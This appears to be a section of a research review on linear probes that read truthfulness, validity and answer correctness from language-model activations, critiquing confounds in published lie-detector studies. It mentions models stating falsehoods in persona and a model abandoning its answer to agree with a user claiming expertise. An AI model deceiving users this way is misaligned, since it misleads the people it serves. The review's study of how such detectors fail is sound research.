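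## Truthfulness probes: negation, likelihood, compliance and familiar wording

A truthfulness probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", is true. It faces the same problem as an answerability probe, but researchers have done more to build test data for truthfulness in which a probe that relies on a suspected cue would give the wrong label.

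The early results were encouraging. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to separate true from false simple statements about cities, animals and other topics, and it succeeded. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that a linear probe can also separate such statements, and that a probe trained on some topics also works on others. Burns and colleagues had already trained a probe without labels, using only the logical relation between an answer and its opposite.

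### What a probe finds without labels

Burns and colleagues' probe gives the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second term stops the probe from giving both versions a probability of one half.

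Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that properties other than truth also minimise this loss. For any property $f$ of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it contains a numeral, a probe that outputs $p^+ = f$ and $p^- = 1 - f$ has zero loss. Training will therefore tend to find whichever property stands out most in the activations. In one experiment, they added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to each film review, and probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by sentiment, the intended target.

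Training with labels limits which features a probe can learn, because its predictions must match the true answers. But the probe can match them equally well by using a cue that agrees with the labels throughout the dataset, as with the numerals in the first section.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained Azaria and Mitchell's probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of those statements. The probes failed, although the negations required no new knowledge.

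Truth probes trained on affirmative statements can fail almost completely on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on affirmative statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they rated almost every false statement above almost every true one. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

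A probe that detects only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. The two match in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones, so the probe would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. But the training statements were all affirmative, so polarity alone could not have separated the true ones from the false ones. An association between the names is the more likely cue.

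Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a model of the activations that explains both the failure and the remedy. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses under negation. On affirmative statements alone, the difference of class means points along $w = t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, truth shifts the activation along $t_G - t_P$, so the probe's score changes in proportion to

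$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The probe transfers if $t_G$ is longer, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and gives reversed scores if $t_P$ is longer. The measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this pattern well. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

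Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives the average of $t_G + t_P$ and $t_G - t_P$. The part that reverses under negation, $t_P$, cancels out, leaving $t_G$. The association between the names now agrees with the label only half the time, so it no longer helps the probe.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. This is plausible, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B that was layer 12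 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found $t_G$ and $t_P$ about equally strong. A later layer might have given a better result for the same model.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated statements and found that they separated true from false as well as the original probes did on the original statements. The information is therefore present for negated statements too, but probes trained only on affirmative statements fail to transfer to them.

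### Role-play and three reversed correlations

A language model can also play a character whose beliefs are false, and it is unclear whose beliefs a truthfulness probe then follows. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used such characters to test eight published designs for detecting lies, deception or falsehood. They wrote short system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for 15 personas. Five exist in reality, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five come from fiction, and five come from history, such as a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B then answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a persona whose beliefs lead to the wrong answer. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant cited evidence that it was real, and the conspiracy theorist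 replied that the government had obviously faked it.

They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even when it fits the persona, because the user receives the same false information either way.

In the first version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can get a perfect score by recognising the persona prompt, without any information about truth. The second version places both answers after the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. This also reverses two other correlations, because the true answer is now less likely than the false one and does not comply with the prompt.

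To find out which cues the probes relied on, von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets. In each set, one cue conflicts with the truth in every item.

| Cue | Example | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier rounds of a quiz gave points for false answers; the next question is whether 11 is prime | Yes | No |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so | 42 | 13 |
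| Instruction compliance | The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

The next table gives the AUROC of selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. The probes in the first two rows are versions of one design.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
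| Plain true and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after a reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
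| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers follow the persona's prompt, scoring the persona's false answer as more honest than the true one in about two thirds of comparisons. The use of prewritten answers doesn't explain the drop, because the same probe reached 0.991 when both answers followed the default assistant's prompt. The probe's score depends on whether the true answer agrees with the prompt.

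The probe trained on replies to the same prompt hardly changed, which makes sense because the prompt carried no information about the label in its training data either.

On the compliance test, every earlier probe except one scored below chance, and most were close to 0. They rated a wrong sum in the correct brackets as more truthful than a correct sum in the wrong brackets. The exception scored 0.956, but this is not evidence that it detects truthfulness. Its scores were reversed on the separate prompts and completely reversed for persona belief, and a reversed probe that follows compliance will rate the correct sum higher because its brackets are wrong.

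The likelihood test is easier than it looks, because a probe could do well by detecting repeated words. In the published example, the prompt includes a "factual assessment" of each question, so the true answer repeats a word the model has just processed.

### Retraining against the cues

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on affirmative and negated facts, adding questions in which an instruction requires the wrong answer. For example, the model is instructed to answer "No" to any question and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as honest and "No" as a lie, although "No" obeys the instruction and the model gives it more than 99% of the probability shared between the two answers. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would therefore get these items wrong.

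Comparing intermediate versions shows that most of the gain on the shared persona prompt came from changing the token position. Moving the original probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn raised its AUROC on that prompt from 0.607 to 0.898, but it still scored only 0.164 on compliance. Adding the questions with a forced wrong answer then raised the compliance score to 1.000 and the persona score to about 0.976.

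Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect results on the three test sets are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those cues. The persona result is more informative, since the probe's training included no personas. The probe also scored 0.978 when both answers followed the default assistant's prompt, where the true answer is the obedient one. This is evidence against the possibility that it had simply learned to treat disobedience as honesty, which would have helped it on both the compliance test and the shared persona prompt.

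The probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 with the shared prompt. Style could also contribute to the persona scores, because the assistant's answers mention "expert consensus" and the conspiracy theorist's do not. The probe was trained on plain facts, so it had little chance to learn this difference directly, but a text-only baseline on the answers would show how strong the cue is.

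The evidence that the probes respond to compliance is stronger than the evidence that compliance caused the earlier failures. Among the earlier probes on Llama, the one with the worst compliance score (0.032) had the best score on the shared persona prompt (0.901). The compliance failure also depends on the model. On Gemma 4, five of the nine compliance scores for earlier probes were above 0.5.

The Gemma 4 results are also the clearest sign that the three tests are incomplete. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three, with 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but scored 0.171 on the shared persona prompt. Something in the persona data other than the three cues as tested must have reversed its scores. It may be an unidentified cue or a broader form of a known one. For instance, staying in character is a kind of compliance that has little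 to do with brackets. Tests like these can show that a probe relies on a particular cue, but passing them all doesn't show that it detects truth.

Likelihood and compliance correlate with truth in ordinary data. They are cues in the sense used here, but not surface confounds, because neither can be determined from a reply's length, words or format alone. Likelihood also depends on the model, and compliance depends on how the reply relates to an instruction. Both may therefore still be present in a dataset on which a TF-IDF classifier scores badly.

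There is also good evidence that such probes detect more than likelihood. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions on topics such as authors and record labels, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and measured how often different scores ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. A linear probe beat the likelihood of the answer in all 12 combinations of model and question type. It also beat asking the model whether an answer was true. The average relative gain over the best of these alternatives was 40%.

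One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, but the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. Every comparison is between answers to the same question, so the probe, unlike the hallucination predictors in the previous section, can't benefit from recognising easy topics.

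### Familiar wording

Truth may also be easier to read from activations when a statement resembles text the model has seen in training. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used four datasets and ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

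They trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset and tested it on statements altered in the same way. A low score therefore means that the activations, at the layer and token used, separate true statements from false ones less well. With negation, a low score could instead come from a mismatch between training and test data.

On the simplest dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the statements became less probable under the model. Most other models showed the same trend. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to the wording seen in training.

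A less dramatic explanation is that the model understands garbled text less well. A typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the statement, which would worsen both the model's judgement and any probe that accurately followed it. When Haller and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether each statement was correct, its answers did get worse, and more steeply than the probes did.

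They tried to address this by selecting questions that the model answers correctly in their original wording, and found about the same decline. But a model that can answer a question may still fail to recognise it after five random edits, so this check doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would keep only statements that the model can restore to their original form, or still classifies correctly after the change, and then measure how well the probes separate the true ones from the false ones.

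The drop in separability after translation is harder to explain as a failure to understand, since fluent French is not garbled text. The French and Spanish versions were no less probable under the model than the English ones, but separability fell further than the change in probability would predict. This also fits poorly with the account given by Haller and colleagues, who use low probability to measure how far a statement is from the training data. Errors by the translation system may explain part of the drop.

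Probe performance fell much more sharply for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, than for the smaller Llama models, while larger models' direct judgements were, if anything, slightly more robust. This suggests that the 70B model could still assess many statements whose truth the probes no longer detected. However, the probes covered only six of the model's 80 layers (16, 20, 24, 28 and two near the end), and Haller and colleagues picked the best layer using the original statements. Bao and colleagues found the clearest separation at layer 33. If a model needs more layers to process unusual text, the signal may have moved to other layers rather than disappeared.

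The effect is also far from universal. In Gemma 3 4B the decline was close to zero on the simplest dataset, and neither Gemma model showed a clear decline on a broad set of exam questions. The experiment establishes that a probe's score on clean, textbook-like sentences overstates how well it will do on messier text, but not that the probe detects familiarity rather than truth.

### Statements about things that do not exist

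Truth probes are usually trained only on true and false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model can have learned to be true or false. They tested three common probes on 16 models and used conformal prediction, a calibration method, to let the probes abstain when a score did not clearly fit one class. The probes still often classified the statements about invented things confidently as true or false. Their scores therefore do not reliably measure how strongly the model's knowledge supports a statement.

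Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a three-class probe, which did better, and they conclude that models hold a third signal distinct from truth and falsehood. But every statement in the third class contains made-up words, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words. A better test would use statements such as "Paris will host the Olympics in 2060", which has no known truth value and contains only familiar words.

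They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites, because the direction separating true statements from the rest does not point exactly away from the direction separating false ones from the rest. The third class could produce this result by itself. Suppose the average true statement lies at $(1, 0)$, the average false one at $(-1, 0)$ and the average invented one at $(0, c)$. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites along one axis. But the difference of means between each class and the average of the other two gives

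$$d_{\text{true}} = \left(\tfrac{3}{2},\, -\tfrac{c}{2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{false}} = \left(-\tfrac{3}{2},\, -\tfrac{c}{2}\right)$$

and these are opposite only if $c = 0$. With $c = 3$ they are at right angles. So the angle between the directions says little about whether truth and falsehood share an axis.

### One truth direction or many

If a model had a single direction for truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on every other kind. Bao and colleagues found evidence of a fairly general direction in capable models, since their probes trained on simple facts also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or".

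Poulis and colleagues found that truthfulness probes can fail to generalize even within one narrow subject. Probes trained on single facts about cities worked on pairs of facts, but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contain a signal for the longer lists that the first probe missed. They attribute this gap to the extra steps needed to count, but note that the statements also get longer as the task gets harder. They also found that adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced probe directions almost at right angles to those without the question.

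Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that a model has truth directions ranging from those useful across many domains to those useful in only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, they tested statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

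The same probes scored an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, a prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie because it violates the user's expectation. The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to cause part of the difficulty with the first kind. Probes for four of the five truth types scored 0.74 on it before that training and 0.62 afterwards.

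A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general direction exists. Strictly, it shows only that one vector can separate true from false in every domain it was trained on. Suppose each domain $d$ had its own truth direction $v_d$, at right angles to all the others, and the probe used their sum:

$$w = \sum_d v_d, \qquad w^\top v_d = \lVert v_d\rVert^2 > 0$$

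This probe would work in every domain even though no two domains had anything in common. Ying and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why adding their general direction to the activations did not make the model more accurate. Transfer from one of the five truth types to another is much better evidence of a shared signal, because the probe could not have learned the second type separately.

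In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) infer that models represent correctness in several independent ways. For each of three benchmarks, covering science, school biology and common misconceptions, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between correct and incorrect answers over 50 questions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most pairs of these directions were nearly at right angles, and no cosine similarity exceeded about 0.31.

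Right angles turn out to be weak evidence for that. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, so two probes can differ mainly in ways that never affect a score. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

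This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Armstrong and colleagues also found that directions can transfer despite a low cosine. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction improved accuracy on biology questions by 20 percentage points over choosing the most likely answer.

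Their study also includes a probe direction that mostly reflected whether an answer was present, rather than whether it was correct. They computed it by subtracting the activation for a question without an answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer. The direction was very consistent across questions, but it picked the right option only 28% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers instead raised accuracy to 67%. Even that direction was sensitive to format. When they used it to choose among answers that a model had written freely, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%, which they attribute to the longer and more varied replies.

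Some of the disagreement is about what counts as lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a true statement as honest when the model is instructed to play someone who is wrong, while Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie when the model is instructed to play someone dishonest. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would match the first set of labels and give the opposite of the second, so a failure on one of these datasets may reflect the dataset's definition of lying rather than a confound in the probe.

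## Validity and reasoning probes: plausibility, dataset format and difficulty

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so it can come apart from the truth of the conclusion. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, they are:

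- Everything with fins lives in the desert. Dolphins have fins. So dolphins live in the desert.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid despite its absurd conclusion, because that conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The second has a true conclusion but is invalid, because replacing "roses" with "dogs" leaves both premises true and makes the conclusion false.

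Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) suggest in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* that valid arguments in everyday text probably tend to have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A probe trained on such arguments could score well on validity by detecting whether the conclusion is believable. Researchers can prevent this by using equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments and giving half of each group plausible conclusions and the other half implausible ones. A probe that detects only plausibility then scores 50% on validity.

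### Plausibility in answers and activations

Language models, like people, tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this tendency in ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They assembled 1,280 syllogisms about related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, covering all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, its accuracy was:

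| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

The average gap within a row was 35 percentage points, and it fell to about 10 when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

To look for the cause, they computed a validity direction and a plausibility direction as differences of class means at the last token before the answer. The plausibility direction came from a separate task in which the models judged single statements true or false. In two models they examined closely, the cosine similarity between the directions was 0.48 to 0.64. For two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another, the cosine similarity with validity was only 0.10 to 0.13 and −0.12 to −0.17.

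Steering gave a matching result. In nine of the ten models, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in at least one layer changed more than 75% of the validity judgements, and the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of truth.

Part of this overlap could come from how they defined the classes. They grouped arguments by the model's own answers, so an invalid argument that the model accepted counted as valid. A model biased towards plausible conclusions will then have more of them in its "valid" class. The published accuracies imply that Qwen2.5-32B accepted 169 of the 384 test arguments, and that 67% of those had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of the ones it rejected. By the same arithmetic as in the first section, this difference of about 0.3 adds 0.3 of the plausibility direction to the validity direction. If the two underlying directions were equally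 long and at right angles, the measured cosine would be

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.29$$

which is about half of what they found.

This can't be the whole explanation. When the model reasons first, the difference in plausibility between accepted and rejected arguments shrinks to about 3 points, yet the overlap across the ten models does not differ significantly between the two ways of prompting. A more likely cause of the remaining overlap is that "valid" and "true" both mean yes. Just before the answer, both directions may contain a shared component for answering yes, which would also explain why each direction can flip the other judgement. Neither control concept has an answer that means yes, so a better control would be an unrelated true-or-false task, such as judging whether a word has five letters.

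Overlap alone does not explain the bias. Step-by-step reasoning removes most of the bias without removing the overlap, so a model can have overlapping directions and still judge validity well. Among answers produced in the same way, greater overlap was associated with greater bias (p = 0.017), but the 57 data points came from only ten models.

A real connection between the two concepts would not be surprising. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that a truth probe's score for a sentence changes when earlier sentences support or contradict it. Validity similarly depends on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. However, the scores also changed with context that should have made no difference.

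### A small set of argument forms

Even when a dataset balances plausibility, a probe could still use the wording of the argument forms as a cue. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 syllogisms that cross validity with plausibility. Linear probes for both properties worked best about three quarters of the way through the models' layers.

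They then used the activations to correct the models' answers. For each new argument, their method finds the training arguments with the most similar activations, checks whether most of them are valid, and steers the model accordingly. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, so the activations must have contained information about validity that the model's answers did not reflect.

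That information could be quite shallow. Each syllogism in this dataset follows one of a limited number of templates, such as "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C". If the same templates occur in the training and test data, a classifier can learn which ones are labelled "valid" without learning anything that would help it judge a new one. Maraia and colleagues' study has a similar problem. They trained small networks to move the activations for an ordinary syllogism towards those for an abstract version, such as "All X need Y". This nearly eliminated the bias in six models, but the data contained only 24 logical forms, and they held none out for testing.

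Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, addressed this by testing each probe on an argument structure absent from its training data. They used 30 structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out for 20 topics, and paired every true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder.

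Most of the edits (527 of 600) reversed the meaning of the conclusion, for instance by adding or removing a negation. A probe could detect many of these from contradictions between the conclusion and the premises, which are easier to detect than a lack of support. But the probe also scored 0.897 on 73 false conclusions made from essentially the same words as the true ones, where counting negations would not help.

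Plausibility could still help the probe, because some edited conclusions may sound odd by themselves. Villuri and colleagues therefore built a second task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about its final position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the statement alone gave no clue to whether it was true. The probe's AUROC was 0.70 on paths of two or three moves and 0.58 on longer ones. These lower scores may reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the missing plausibility cue.

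Most of the validity signal was present in the model's output. The difference between the model's internal scores for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 0.887, but "YES" always scored higher, so accuracy was only 50%. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised it to 81%.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used a design that makes word counts useless. It combines four forms of argument about a rule, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink":

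| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | No |

The first two arguments contain the same words in a different order, and so do the last two. Validity depends on the combination of whether the premise contains a negation and which half of the rule it concerns, and neither predicts validity alone. The full set of 10,720 arguments also includes rules with a negated second half and versions with made-up words, which are neither plausible nor implausible.

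Linear probes identified validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. A linear probe can't combine the two features if the activations represent them only separately, so the models have probably already combined them by those layers.

Kean and Boix-Adsera also searched for the smallest part of the activations that preserves the model's answers on this task. Removing two dimensions from Qwen's activations at layer 22, or one from Gemma's at layer 21, reduced accuracy on these arguments to about chance but hardly changed accuracy on general knowledge and multiplication. The effect also appeared with made-up words and with phrasings not used in the search.

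They describe the result as core machinery for logic. A single dimension is enough to encode whether an argument is valid, but hardly enough to compute it, so they may have found where the model transmits the result of its reasoning rather than where it reasons. This makes little difference to the question of confounds, because the signal tracks validity even when words, negation and plausibility do not, and the model depends on that signal.

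### One benchmark for each kind of reasoning

Other studies ask whether a model has separate representations for different kinds of reasoning. Philosophers traditionally distinguish deduction, which derives what must follow from the premises, from induction, which generalises from observed cases, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested this on 750 questions, 250 from each of three benchmarks:

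| Benchmark | Assigned type | Task | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deduction | Logic questions about a passage | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Induction | Science questions | 4 |
| αNLI | Abduction | Choose what best explains two observations | 2 |

A logistic regression trained on Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%.

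The second result adds nothing to the first. Every LogiQA question has the label "deduction" and no other question does, so the two probes had the same inputs and the same labels under different names, and their scores had to match.

There is still good reason to think that the probe relies on the benchmark. The three sources differ in subject, length and layout, and a model's activations reflect all of these. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) compared the same deductions on different topics and found that the activations of Qwen3 0.6B grouped mainly by topic, while the logical form was visible in how the activations changed from one step to the next. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that ARC questions may involve several types of reasoning, so the predictions of a probe that tracked the reasoning needed for each question should sometimes differ from the assigned labels. Their probe's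 predictions always matched the labels.

Sahoo and colleagues' main evidence is a test in which they tried to remove the influence of format. They used a regression to predict each activation from the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. New probes trained on what was left scored about 33.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

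But the regression removes any difference between the averages of the three groups, whatever caused it. Let $m_c$ be the average activation for benchmark $c$, so that the activation for question $i$ is

$$h_i = m_{c(i)} + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the question's deviation from its group average. The regression has the source as an input, so it can predict $m_{c(i)}$ for every question. Subtracting the prediction leaves roughly $e_i$, which averages zero in all three groups. When balanced groups have identical averages, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every feature a weight of zero, and it can only guess.

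So a model with a perfect "deduction" direction, active on every LogiQA question and on no others, would have produced the same 33.5%. The same procedure would make a language probe fail if all the French texts in a dataset came from one source and all the Japanese texts from another, but that failure wouldn't show that the model can't tell French from Japanese. Source and type of reasoning are the same variable in this dataset, so removing one removes the other. The result therefore leaves open whether the model represents types of reasoning.

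Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and response length, but leave this for future work. This would not settle the question, because they found that a probe separates LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly even though both have four options, and the remaining difference could be subject matter or reasoning. A more useful design would compare several types of reasoning within one benchmark, which they also propose, or take each type from several sources and test the probe on an unseen source.

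One of the reported baselines looks wrong. A classifier given only the number of options supposedly scored 33.3%, which the paper cites as evidence that the number is an easy cue, but guessing among the three labels would give the same score. A working classifier would score 66.7%, because it would recognise every αNLI question by its two options and guess correctly between the two remaining labels half the time.

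#### Written reasoning and steering

Sahoo and colleagues also looked for differences in behaviour. They assigned each written solution to the closest of three short descriptions, one each for deduction, induction and abduction. These assignments matched the benchmark's labels 42.5% of the time, which they interpret as a largely uniform way of reasoning. However, they had stated that agreement significantly above 33.3% would indicate that the model adapts its strategy, and 42.5% is more than five standard errors above that level if it covers all 750 solutions. The excess might come from subject matter, since the comparison also used activations, but it is not evidence of uniformity.

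In the steering experiment, they took at most 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added a direction pointing from one type of reasoning to another. The model then got 40.0% of them right. With 20 random directions of the same size, the average was 31.7%. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction, which gives

$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286$$

This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. The paper's rules for choosing the number of random directions imply that 40.0% is either 6 of 15 questions or 4 of 10, so the difference from the random average is about one question. With only 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (0.048), which would require the chosen direction to beat all 20. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

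### Difficulty as a cue to correctness

Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model's reasoning will lead to the right answer, sometimes from its first few tokens. A probe might score well because the activations reveal how this particular attempt is going, or only because they reveal how hard the problem is.

A score that reflects only problem difficulty can still separate correct attempts from incorrect ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two problems, solving the easy one 90 times and the hard one 10 times. A score that is high for every attempt at the easy problem and low for every attempt at the hard one does not distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Yet comparing each of the 100 correct attempts with each of the 100 incorrect ones gives 8,100 pairs in the right order, 1,800 ties and 100 pairs in the wrong order,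 for an AUROC of 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits this measure into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are on the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for both attempts in such a pair, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18. If a study records only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and we cannot tell from the pooled score alone whether a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

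To measure the effect in real data, Bulut used 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 maths problems. Bulut scored each solution without using the solution itself, by taking the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. For 92% of the problems, the score relied on a single other attempt. It reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range Bulut gives for published probes. On 64 difficult science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B, it reached 0.917.

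These figures show that difficulty could account for scores as high as the published ones, but not that it does, because the measure uses the outcomes of other attempts, which a probe doesn't have. Bulut therefore reconstructed one type of published probe, which reads the activations at the first four tokens of the reasoning. The dataset had 256 attempts per problem by a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe scored 0.849 on attempts pooled across problems, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Among attempts at the same problem, its average AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527.

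The within-problem result covers only the 22 problems with enough variation in outcome, but those contained 94% of the failures. The result is strong evidence that this probe mostly detected difficulty. It is weaker evidence about probes that read activations late in the reasoning, after the model has reached an intermediate answer, because by then there is more to detect.

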